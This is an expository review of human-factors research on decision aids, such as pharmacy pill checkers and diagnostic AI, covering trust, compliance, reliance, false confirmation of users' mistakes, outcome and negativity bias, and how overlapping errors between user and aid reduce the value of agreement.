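# Decision aids that work from human-processed information: effects on trust, compliance and reliance, and what they mean for design

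## What a decision aid can be given to work with, and how trust in it is measured

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a confirmation but leaves the final decision to them. Airport screeners, pharmacists, doctors, pilots and soldiers use such software. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked when people trust and follow these aids, and whether their trust and compliance match the quality of the advice. Aids also differ in the information they work from. Some examine the same evidence as the user, while others start from something the user has already done, written down or decided.

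*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two kinds of decision aid. A combat identification aid scans the surroundings for threats and advises a soldier, who has access to the same raw information. In the pharmacy example, a pharmacist reads a prescription, fills a bottle and puts it in front of a camera. The aid identifies the pills in the picture and compares them with the prescription, then gives a green light if the two match and a red flag if they differ. The paper calls the pharmacy aid's input "human-processed data" because the pharmacist has already chosen the pills.

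*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) simulated a military decision aid. Active-duty soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure walk towards them and judged from its camouflage whether it was friend or enemy. In some blocks, a display above the figure estimated the chance that it was an enemy. When a clearly patterned figure started nearby, the soldiers kept their habitual caution about calling it an enemy, regardless of the display. When it started far away, that caution disappeared if the estimate was on screen, which the researchers interpreted as greater trust in the aid. The soldiers could compare the estimate with their own view of the figure, and they seem to have relied on the estimate more when that view was poor.

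Nothing the soldier does affects the identity of the approaching figure, whereas the contents of the bottle depend on the pharmacist, and the aid checks whether the pharmacist made a mistake.

### Raw input and three kinds of processed input

Raw input is evidence that no person has selected, acted on or judged before it reaches the aid, such as a temperature reading or a camera's view of a street. Processed input is input that a person has already shaped. It may be the user's work, something the user has made or handled, like the filled bottle. It may also be the user's report, like the aircraft weights a pilot types into a take-off calculator or the symptoms a nurse selects from a menu. A third kind is the user's conclusion, like a diagnosis a doctor enters before asking for treatment advice.

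These kinds differ in how much of the original evidence survives. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) tested a pill-checking aid with 50 licensed pharmacists. The aid displays whether a pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove on a tablet) match the prescription. If a pharmacist takes medication Z from the shelf believing it is X, the bottle still contains Z, and the photograph shows Z's imprint. The aid may misread the photograph, but the pharmacist's mistaken belief doesn't change what the photograph shows.

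A typed number gives the aid much less to work with. Suppose a pilot enters 57 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 75. If 57 tonnes is a possible weight for that aircraft, the aid calculates take-off speeds that are correct for 57 tonnes but wrong for 75. A range check would reject 5.7 tonnes but accept 57, so catching the error takes a second source, such as a weight sensor in the landing gear. Reports made up of many items can also be incomplete. A nurse who suspects influenza may select fever and cough and never record the stiff neck that points to meningitis. The aid then receives a consistent set of symptoms that already favours the nurse's suspicion.

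An aid that receives only a conclusion, such as "influenza", does not receive even the symptoms behind it, such as fever and cough. It can check whether a drug suits influenza, but not whether the patient has influenza.

Most working aids combine several inputs, so the labels apply to each input and not to the aid as a whole. The pill checker needs both the photograph, which shows the user's work, and the prescription record, which somebody entered. If a clerk recorded the wrong drug and the pharmacist filled the order as recorded, the pills match the record and the aid approves the wrong medicine.

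The labels also depend on who the user is. In the 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, pharmacists judged photographs of bottles they had not filled. The photographs came from a mail-order pharmacy where a robot counts the pills, fills the bottles and photographs the contents. The pharmacist and the aid judged the same photograph, so the experiment is closer to the soldier's situation than its subject suggests. If the pharmacist had also filled the bottle, the same photograph would count as the user's work.

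### A hard case: the opened pill dispenser

Home medication systems are a difficult case for these definitions. Some dispensers record each time a patient opens a compartment, and software counts each opening as a dose taken. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) warns that people may overestimate how strong this evidence is and assume that a patient who had access to a medicine swallowed it.

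Whether the log counts as raw input depends on the question. If the question is whether the lid opened at 8:02, the log is raw input, because a sensor produced it. If the question is whether the patient took the pill, the log is a trace of something the patient did, and it belongs with the user's work. It is also a poor trace, because a patient who opens the lid, answers the telephone and forgets the pill leaves the same entry as one who swallows it. The photograph of the bottle shows the pills themselves, whereas the log records only that the lid was opened.

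What kind of input an aid has therefore depends on what the aid infers from it and whether a user's mistake would show in the data, not on whether it is called "sensor data". Adding a button marked "taken" does not remove the problem, because it only adds a report to the trace, and a patient who presses it from habit without taking the medication makes both wrong.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

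*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The pharmacist is in such a situation, because she cannot be sure that the bottle is right and will have harmed a patient if it is wrong. Other writers define trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as risky behaviour itself. Lee and See separate trust from both by treating it as the attitude in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

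Researchers measure the attitude by asking for it, and they do so in different ways. A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one figure for the whole experience. Both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues instead asked for a rating on a sliding scale after every trial with the aid. This yields a trust adjustment, the change in a user's rating from one trial to the next:

trust adjustment on trial *i* = trust after trial *i* − trust after trial *i* − 1

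A user who moves the trust slider from 70 to 61 after a bad recommendation has an adjustment of −9. A hundred ratings give 99 adjustments, because the first has no earlier rating to compare it with. Repeated ratings distinguish users whose final scores are similar, such as one who stayed near 70 throughout and one who fell to 40 after an error and then returned to about 70.

What people do with the advice needs separate measures. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes between compliance, which is acting as the aid advises when it signals a problem, and reliance, which is acting as it advises when it signals that all is well. Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely for any dependence on automation, but the narrower sense suits a checking aid better because a pharmacist may take every warning seriously and still open some bottles that got a green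 light.

### Four outcomes when the signal is the user's own mistake

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or device distinguishes a rare event, the signal, from ordinary background, the noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies it to a factory worker who sorts defective items from intact ones with the help of an automatic classifier. The signal is a defect, which neither the worker nor the classifier caused. The paper treats both as detectors whose information only partly overlaps, since a second detector with identical information would be redundant.

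For an aid that checks the user's work, the signal is the user's mistake. The table gives the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for a pharmacist who fills 220 bottles and gets 20 wrong.

| | The aid warns | The aid passes the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist filled it wrongly | Hit: 16 | Miss: 4 |
| The pharmacist filled it correctly | False alarm: 24 | Correct pass: 176 |

The hit rate, often called sensitivity in pharmacy research, is the share of real mistakes that draw a warning, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The four misses in the table are cases of incorrect reassurance, in which the aid confirms a choice the user has already got wrong. Lester, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, cite a simulated task in which people without an aid detected between 88.2% and 94.2% of wrongly filled prescriptions. The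 false alarm rate is the share of correct bottles that draw a warning, here 24 of 200, or 12%.

When the signal is the user's own mistake, its frequency depends on the user's skill, unlike in baggage screening or factory work. A pharmacist's skill affects the number of wrong bottles, but a screener's skill doesn't affect the number of guns in suitcases. The same aid can therefore seem worse to a better pharmacist, because a larger share of its warnings are false. If a more careful colleague makes 5 mistakes alongside 200 correct fills, the aid, at the same rates, gives 4 true warnings and 24 false ones. One warning in seven is then right, compared with two in five for the first pharmacist.

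Where to set the threshold for a warning depends on how common mistakes are and on what each outcome costs. Douer and Meyer give the standard formula for a detector working alone, where *p* is the probability of a signal and *V* the value of each outcome:

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V* correct pass − *V* false alarm) / (*V* hit − *V* miss)]

The quantity β is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "mistake" than under "no mistake" before a warning is worth giving. In their factory, 40% of items were defective. A correct decision earned 1 point, rejecting an intact item lost 1 and accepting a defective one lost 2. The odds that an item was intact were 1.5, and the gap in value between a correct pass and a false alarm was 2/3 of the gap between catching and missing a defect. Multiplying the two gives a β of 1. Dispensing errors are much rarer. Kim and colleagues say the rate can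 exceed 1%, and at 1% the odds of no mistake are 99. To bring β back to 1, the gap in value between catching and missing a mistake would have to be 99 times the gap between a correct pass and a false alarm. That may well be reasonable for a drug that could kill the patient, but the designer then has to accept many false alarms.

An aid can also reach the right outcome for the wrong reason. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues, the pharmacist has filled the bottle with Z instead of X, and the aid misidentifies the pills as Y. Since Y is not X either, the aid still correctly raises a red flag. An accuracy figure for such an aid therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it measures how well the aid recognises pills or how well it detects mistakes.

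### The compliance and reliance ratios

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, turned Meyer's two responses into simple ratios. Certified airport screeners and students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of them with an aid. For those who had it, the researchers calculated:

compliance = times the user reported a target after the aid signalled one / times the aid signalled a target

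reliance = times the user cleared the bag after the aid signalled no target / times the aid signalled no target

In the pharmacy table, the aid warned about 40 bottles and passed 180. If the pharmacist accepts 30 of the warnings and refills those bottles, compliance is 30/40, or 75%. If the pharmacist dispenses 171 of the passed bottles unchanged, reliance is 171/180, or 95%.

Neither figure shows whether the pharmacist followed the aid when it was right. The 30 accepted warnings could be all 16 hits and 14 false alarms, so that every flagged mistake is corrected, or 6 hits and all 24 false alarms, so that 10 flagged mistakes reach patients. What counts as acting on a warning also matters. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as one who quickly turns attention to the alarm and begins a response. By that definition, a pharmacist who reopens all 40 flagged bottles, refills the 16 wrong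 ones and dispenses the rest has complied every time, and has handled every flagged bottle correctly. The ratio based on final decisions would be 16/40, or 40%.

The screeners' compliance averaged 76% and their reliance 96%, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped the screeners judge how good the aid was, since its warnings were right about 75% of the time and it never missed a target. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that every bag the aid passed was free of targets, and a skilled screener would have cleared most of those bags without looking at the aid. Based on the averages for participants who had no aid, unaided screeners would have cleared about 94% of target-free bags and unaided students about 89%, very close to the reliance of the aided groups. The ratio measures agreement with the aid,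 whether participants followed it or reached the right answer independently.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, avoid this confusion by comparing people with themselves. Their participants first sorted products without help, which gave each of them a baseline cut-off, *c*, for how readily they called a product faulty:

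*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, and the rates are the person's own. Compliance is how far the cut-off drops when the aid signals a fault, and reliance is how far it rises when the aid signals none. For example, someone who has 80% hits and 20% false alarms when working alone has a cut-off of 0. If red signals move that person to 90% hits and 40% false alarms, the cut-off falls to about −0.51 and compliance is 0.51. A person who ignores the aid scores zero on both measures, even if they often agree with it. Both measures require a block of unaided trials, which a working pharmacy would rarely have on record.

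### Following too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the field its terms for poor use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped.

Automation bias is a form of misuse particular to decision aids. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) take the term from Mosier and Skitka, who used it for decisions that lean heavily on automatic advice instead of a thorough look at all the available information. This bias can lead to commission errors, in which people follow wrong recommendations. Manzey and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The user may never check the advice against other evidence, or may check, find a contradiction and follow the aid anyway. Their experiments suggested a third, in which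 people look at the contradicting information without taking it in. In earlier studies with a simulated life-support system, 21% to 75% of participants accepted a false diagnosis from the aid, and most of them had not fully checked it.

These failures need different remedies. Making the bottle easier to open and inspect helps a pharmacist who does not look, but it does little for one who reads the wrong imprint and concludes that the manufacturer must have changed the tablet.

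Disuse is just as easy to produce in the laboratory. In a study by Wiczorek and Meyer, some participants gave too little weight to the signals of an aid that was right 90% of the time and better at the task than they were. Others, given an aid that was worse at the task than they were, used it more than they should have.

### Why a trust rating and actual use can part ways

Lee and See argue that trust guides the use of automation but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether operators act on their trust. A pharmacist may double-check an aid's green light on a quiet morning but accept it when there is a queue at the counter, while trusting the aid equally both times.

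The measurements support this, though the samples are small. In the baggage study, screeners rated their trust at 4.3 on a seven-point scale and students rated theirs at 4.0. This difference was not statistically significant, yet the groups' compliance differed by 18 percentage points. Among the 15 students, those who trusted the aid more complied more (a correlation of 0.56). Among the 12 screeners the correlation was close to zero, and trust was not related to reliance in either group. Wiczorek and Meyer, who used the baseline method with 80 participants, found that people who trusted the aid more relied on it more. Self-confidence had no effect, although they had expected it to reduce reliance.

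In both experiments by Kim and colleagues, participants made a decision, learned whether they and the aid had been right, and only then rated their trust. The rating after trial 12 therefore cannot explain the decision in trial 12, though the rating after trial 11 might. An error by the aid can lower trust only if the user finds out about it. Participants in the experiments always found out, whereas a pharmacist whose aid has passed a wrong bottle may learn of it weeks later from a patient, or never.

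## When an aid wrongly confirms the user's mistake

A pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong pills may still notice the mistake before handing it over. A checking aid should make that more likely, but if it misidentifies the pills as the prescribed ones, it gives her a reason to stop looking. In a 2023 experiment, Kim and colleagues measured what people do after such a confirmation and how their trust changes once they learn that it was wrong.

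### Five combinations of choice and identification

Kim and colleagues distinguish five combinations when a prescription is for medication X and the pharmacist fills the bottle with X or, by mistake, with Z:

| Pills in the bottle | The aid identifies them as | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Green | Correct pass |
| X | Y | Red | False alarm |
| Z | Z | Red | Hit, for the right reason |
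| Z | Y | Red | Hit, for the wrong reason |
| Z | X | Green | Miss (incorrect reassurance) |

The aid misidentifies the pills in three of the five rows but gives bad advice in only two of them. Any misidentification causes a false alarm when the bottle is right, but when the bottle is wrong, a misidentification leads to bad advice only if the aid mistakes the pills for the prescribed drug.

A hit for the wrong reason may be easier to dismiss than an ordinary hit. Suppose the screen shows the name and picture of Y, but the pills in the bottle look nothing like Y. The pharmacist may decide that the aid has malfunctioned and ignore the warning, even though the bottle is wrong. She would not have this reason to ignore a plain red light, because it shows no name or picture to compare with the pills.

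A hit for the wrong reason cannot occur in tasks with only two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "not cancer", because a user and an aid that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

### The mental-rotation experiment

Kim and colleagues did not use pills. They gave 35 university students a mental-rotation task, a common test of spatial ability in which people judge whether two drawings show the same three-dimensional object from different angles. The students, whose average age was 22, earned 10 dollars plus a bonus of up to 10 dollars for good performance. Each completed 60 trials, which ran as follows:

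1. The student saw a reference object and five pictures, and had 15 seconds to pick the picture that showed the same object. One picture was correct. Two were rotated mirror images of the reference object, and two showed different objects.
2. The student rated their confidence in the choice on a sliding scale.
3. The aid displayed the object that it recognised in the chosen picture.
4. The student had 10 seconds to click "I was right" or "I was wrong".
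5. A feedback page showed the student's first choice, the aid's identification and the correct answer. The student then rated their trust in the aid.

The simulated aid had fixed error rates. It identified the chosen picture correctly in 70% of trials and displayed some other object in 20%. In the remaining 10% it displayed the reference object, whatever the student had picked. This raised the aid's accuracy to 80% when the student had picked correctly, but wrongly confirmed the choice when the student had made a mistake.

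Students gained 2 points for a right first choice and 2 for a right final answer, and lost 2 for each wrong one. They lost 4 points for missing the first deadline and 2 for missing the second. After a wrong first choice, the right final answer was "I was wrong", and students didn't have to find the correct picture at that stage. A student whose first choice was wrong therefore scored 0 for the trial if they admitted the mistake and lost 4 points if they stood by it.

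As with a pill checker in the pharmacy, which does not choose the bottle from the shelf, the aid checked only the picture the student had chosen and did not search all five for the answer.

### Accuracy, speed and trust in the two cases

Kim and colleagues concentrated on the two cases in which both the student and the aid were wrong. These are the averages across students:

| | Wrong identification that still warned | Incorrect reassurance |
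|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Trust adjustment | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Confidence in first choice | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Time to first choice | 12.5 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

After incorrect reassurance, students recognised their mistake only about a quarter of the time, and they answered a second and a half faster. Their trust also fell more. All three differences were statistically significant.

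The bottom two rows describe what students did before the aid displayed anything, so any differences there should be due to chance. Neither difference was significant, though the one in confidence came fairly close (*p* = 0.074). Students were somewhat surer of the wrong choices that the aid later confirmed, so they might have kept more of those choices even without its confirmation.

The difference of 38.5 percentage points in final accuracy is between cases where the aid confirmed a mistake and cases where it contradicted one. No students took a second look without an aid, so the difference does not show how much harm the confirmation did by itself. If unaided students would have admitted 45% of their mistakes, the false confirmation lowered that figure by 21 points and the contradiction raised it by 18. If they would have admitted only 25%, the confirmation did almost no harm and the contradiction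 produced nearly the whole difference.

### Does low accuracy show that users trusted the aid too much?

Students who see a confirmation do not know whether it is false, so they have to decide how to treat confirmations in general. Being misled by a false one therefore does not necessarily mean that they trusted the aid too much, although that reading fits what Kim and colleagues write, which is that the reassurance led participants to make the wrong final decision quickly.

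Consider 100 trials, and assume that the student's first choice is wrong in half of them. At the experiment's error rates, the aid would respond as follows:

| | Aid displays the reference object | Aid displays another object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First choice wrong | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The aid confirms 45 choices, of which 40 are right and 5 (11%) are wrong. It displays a different object 55 times, and in 45 of those trials (82%) the student's choice is wrong. Since a right final answer earns as many points as a wrong one loses, a student with no further evidence does best to accept every confirmation.

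That student would still score 0% on the incorrect reassurance trials, because those trials include only the cases where the policy fails. The real students scored 24.2%, so they accepted false confirmations less often than they would have under this sensible policy.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that half of first choices are wrong. Four of the 35 students never experienced incorrect reassurance, which suggests a lower error rate. If the aid displayed the reference object regardless of the choice in 6 of the 60 trials, a student who was wrong half the time would have a 1 in 64 chance of being right on all six. The expected number of such students among 35 is about 0.5. An error rate of 30% would produce about four, although a few unusually skilled students could also explain that number. At that error rate, only 3 of 59 confirmations would be wrong. Even if a student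 picked among the five pictures at random, and so was wrong 80% of the time, 16 of 24 confirmations would be right. Accepting every confirmation would lead to more wrong answers than right ones only if more than eight in nine first choices were wrong.

The students' response to the warnings is harder to judge. When the aid displayed the wrong object but still warned them, they scored 62.7%, whereas always following the aid would have given 100%. They may have given the warnings too little weight, or some may have noticed that the displayed object matched neither the reference nor the picture they had chosen. Once they knew that the aid had misidentified the picture, its output could not help them judge their own choice, because in the table the aid displays the wrong object for 10 right choices and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy for wrong choices that the aid identified correctly would help to separate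 excessive doubt from reasonable doubt, but Kim and colleagues published figures for only the two cases above.

Low accuracy after reassurance therefore neither proves overtrust nor rules it out. Some students may have clicked "I was right" without looking again, and missed a mirror image they would otherwise have noticed. A better test would vary how often the aid's confirmations were wrong. If most of them were wrong and students still accepted three-quarters, they would clearly be trusting the aid too much.

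A policy that makes sense when only points are at stake may be reckless with medicines, because the wrong drug can kill and opening a bottle to check takes seconds. If 11% of green lights were wrong and a second look always revealed the mistake, looking again would be worthwhile whenever dispensing the wrong drug did more than nine times as much harm as the delay from checking.

People may also accept false confirmations because they treat an aid's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did this, and also gave AI predictions too little weight. Someone who makes both mistakes can undervalue an aid in general and still read too much into its agreement. The students in the rotation task could reasonably have assumed independence, because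 the simulated aid did not make more errors on the pictures that people found difficult. A real pill checker, however, may well confuse the same similar-looking tablets as the pharmacist.

### Limits of the experiment

The study's most important limit is that every student used an aid that worked from processed information. Kim and colleagues present their findings as evidence about such aids, but they had no comparison group to test whether the type of input caused the effect. That group would need an aid that received the reference object and all five pictures, solved the puzzle itself and sometimes named the same wrong picture as the student. If students accepted that aid's agreement just as often, the effect would be due to the agreement rather than the type of input.

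Incorrect reassurance, the key case, was also rare. At an error rate of one half, each student would have received it about three times, so a student's accuracy in those cases could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The four students who never received it contributed to only one of the two columns of results.

The statistical analysis seems to treat the two columns as separate groups, although the same students appear in both. Kim and colleagues describe a repeated-measures analysis, which compares each person with themselves. A test's degrees of freedom reflect how much independent data it uses, and with 31 students who met both cases, they would normally be 1 and 30. Kim and colleagues report 1 and 64, which would be correct for two separate groups of 35 and 31 people (35 + 31 − 2 = 64).

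The published averages and standard deviations support this interpretation. Treating the two columns as separate groups gives *F* statistics of about 25.6 for accuracy and 8.5 for trust, close to the paper's 25.63 and 8.57. The *F* statistic compares the difference between averages with the variation among people.

This error probably doesn't overturn the results. If each student's two scores were unrelated, a correct paired test on 31 students with the same averages would give a *t* statistic of about 4.9 for accuracy and 2.8 for trust. Both are above the usual significance threshold of about 2.0, so the difference in accuracy is fairly secure and the difference in trust is less so.

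The paper also gives the difference in trust as 8.98 points, but the averages it reports, −0.8 and −7.0, differ by only 6.2. The published *F* statistic is consistent with 6.2, whereas a difference of 8.98 would have produced an *F* of about 18.

### Wrong confirmation from aids that examine raw input

People also accepted false agreement in other experiments, where the aid assessed the evidence independently of the user. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested 75 adults' memory for pictures. Participants saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, an aid recommended "left" or "right", and they chose again.

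Because there were only two pictures, a wrong recommendation after a wrong choice always confirmed that choice, even though the aid did not take the choice into account. In this situation, 68 participants kept a wrong answer at least once, and only one ever switched to the right picture. Participants had little reason to switch, since they could not check their memory against anything.

Doctors, who can look at the evidence again, show a similar pattern. Rikard Rosenbacke, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, calls the error "false confirmation". Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) responded to Rosenbacke's work in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, analysing the diagnoses of 109 clinicians who had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion alone, then again at least two weeks later with advice from an AI that examined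 the image and explained its conclusion.

When the clinicians' first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it in 199 of 359 cases (55%) if the AI was right and in 19 of 150 cases (13%) if the AI was also wrong. This gap of 43 percentage points is close to the 38.5 in the rotation task, but the two tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. The result does show that a gap of this size can arise with an aid that receives raw input.

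A smaller study by Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. They made 330 diagnoses in all, and false confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors. The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, because a physician who was already wrong might have stayed wrong without it. According to interviews during the task, however, when the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, the physicians seemed to trust it blindly and did not look for more information.

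The finding bears on a proposal by the ethicists Kempt and Nagel, who would let an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis and call in another doctor only if it differed significantly from the physician's. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn of false confirmation under such an arrangement. No other doctor would review the cases in which the physician and the AI had made the same mistake.

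The effect also appears in numerical estimates, which can be wrong by different amounts. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own earlier, mistaken one. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, so they put a timer on half of the images. The timer made the experts rely more on the AI overall, but it weakened their tendency to favour AI estimates near their own.

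### Outcome bias

In the rotation task, trust fell by 7.0 points after incorrect reassurance but by only 0.8 after a wrong identification that still produced a warning. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, which is judging advice by how the decision turned out rather than by whether the advice was correct. They argue that the aid misidentified the picture in both cases, but students ended up with more wrong answers after reassurance and so lost more trust in it.

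Outcome bias is well established. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate medical decisions and gambles after learning the results. The raters knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of these experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants told that it succeeded rated the decision to operate roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those told that it failed. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

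Participants were randomly assigned an ending to read, so the outcome must have caused the difference in ratings. The effect of the outcome is harder to isolate in studies of decision aids, because users help determine it. Yang and colleagues compared trials in which the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when the participant ended with the wrong answer and 3.7 points when the participant ended with the right one. Participants who ended up wrong had given up a correct answer on the aid's recommendation, while the others had ignored the recommendation, perhaps because they already doubted the aid. The extra loss of trust may partly reflect annoyance at being led away from a right answer.

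Yang and colleagues found that when the advice was correct, the outcome had no clear effect on trust. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants used the advice to correct a mistake and by 1.6 when they ignored it and stayed wrong. The researchers suggest that people may take some of the credit for a good result and so give the aid less.

Outcome bias of this size explains little of the difference in trust in the rotation task. Wrong final answers were 38.5 percentage points more common after reassurance than after the mistaken warning. If a wrong outcome lowers trust by an extra 1.3 points, as in the memory task, outcome bias would account for about half a point of the 6.2-point difference. To explain all of it, a wrong final answer would have to lower trust by about 16 points more than a right one.

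A simpler explanation is that the advice differed in quality. The mistaken warning was still right that students had chosen wrongly, while the reassurance falsely told them that they had chosen correctly. Students who cared mainly about whether the aid had caught their mistake had good reason to lose more trust in it after the false reassurance. The mistaken identification may still have lowered their trust a little, since trust fell slightly after these useful warnings, whereas correct advice raised it in the memory task.

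Kim and colleagues have better evidence for outcome bias from a comparison that keeps the type of advice fixed. Within each of the five combinations, students lost more trust when their final answer was wrong. But as in the memory task, the students who ended up right after a false confirmation had rejected it.

If outcome bias does affect trust in checking aids, careful users will be too forgiving of the aid's errors. A pharmacist who opens the bottle after a wrong green light and finds the mistake prevents the harm, so her trust in the aid may hardly fall. Yet the aid has failed as badly as it would have if a patient had received the bottle.

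### Negativity bias

Trust also tends to fall more after an error than it rises after a success, which researchers call negativity bias. In the memory task, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Among participants who were right both before and after the advice, trust rose by 1.2 points if the aid was right and fell by 3.7 if it was wrong. At those rates, it takes about three correct recommendations to regain the trust lost after one error.

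Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry, but with very few errors. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray introduced two faults in 50 trials of a simulated pasteurisation plant. Failures that rare might affect trust strongly just because they are surprising. Yang and colleagues gave different groups an aid that was correct in 70%, 80% or 90% of 40 trials, so the least reliable aid failed 12 times. Errors still had the larger effect, and the aid's reliability did not significantly change how much trust moved after a single success or failure. Participants with a less reliable aid ended with lower trust because they experienced more errors. After the last trial, average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

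Kim and colleagues found the same asymmetry in most of the five combinations in the rotation task. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong choice and second most when it rejected a right one. In the memory task, trust fell slightly less when the aid confirmed a wrong answer (4.2 points) than when it led participants to abandon a right one (5.0 points), although this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). Whether a false confirmation reduces trust more than a false alarm may therefore depend on the task.

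In *Beyond Binary Decisions* (*Human Factors*), Kim, Lester and Yang (2025) examined how different types of AI error affect trust and performance. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) cite the paper as evidence of negativity bias, and note that most such evidence comes from simplified tasks and non-experts. They found the same asymmetry in licensed pharmacists.

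## What agreement is worth when user and aid make the same errors

When a pharmacist gets a green light, the chance that the bottle is still wrong depends on how common wrong bottles are and how often the aid passes them. It also depends on whether the aid tends to fail on the same bottles that she misjudges.

### From a green light to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the error rate with the aid's performance. If *e* is the share of bottles that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong bottles that the aid passes and *s* the share of right bottles that it passes, then:

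P(wrong, given a green light) = *e* × *m* / [*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *s*]

In the pharmacy trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), the aid approved 2 of 24 wrong fills and 60 of 76 right ones. The paper puts dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions. At that rate, 1,500 of every 100,000 bottles would be wrong. The aid would approve 125 of those and about 77,760 of the 98,500 right ones, so about 0.16% of the approved bottles would be wrong.

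The same aid gives very different assurance at other error rates. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* cites a study of community pharmacies that found 278 errors in 109,558 prescriptions, which is the lowest rate in the table. The highest rate is from the trial.

| Share of all fills that are wrong | Share of approved fills that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.03% (1 in 3,700) |
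| 1.5% | 0.16% (1 in 620) |
| 24% | 3.2% (1 in 31) |

In every row, a green light divides the odds of a mistake by about 9.5, because the aid shows green for 79% of correct fills and 8.3% of wrong ones. The aid's real accuracy was about 98.5%, but the researchers lowered it to 79% so that participants would see enough errors, so neither percentage describes the aid in normal use.

According to Lester and colleagues, errors occur at a rate of 1.5% despite pharmacists' careful checking, so a person has already missed these errors. An aid that passes 8.3% of all wrong fills may pass a much larger share of the ones that people miss.

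Suppose instead that 1.5% of bottles are wrong before anyone checks them, and that the pharmacist's own inspection misses one wrong bottle in ten and rejects no right ones. Out of 100,000 bottles, she accepts 150 wrong ones, or 0.15% of all those she accepts. If the aid's errors are independent of hers, it passes 12 or 13 of the 150, and about 1 in 6,200 of the bottles that both accept is wrong. If it passes half of the 150, the figure is about 1 in 1,040. In the worst case, all 125 wrong bottles that the aid passes are among the 150 she missed. The risk after a green light is then 0.16%, so the aid's approval gives her no extra assurance.

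### How overlap multiplies joint errors

The general formula for error overlap uses the user's error rate, *p*h, the aid's error rate, *p*a, and the correlation between their errors, *r*. The correlation is 0 if the aid is equally likely to fail whether or not the user does, and 1 if they only ever fail together.

P(both wrong) = *p*h × *p*a + *r* × √[*p*h(1 − *p*h) × *p*a(1 − *p*a)]

If the user and the aid are each wrong 2% of the time, the results are as follows:

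| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Share of the user's errors that the aid shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 31% |
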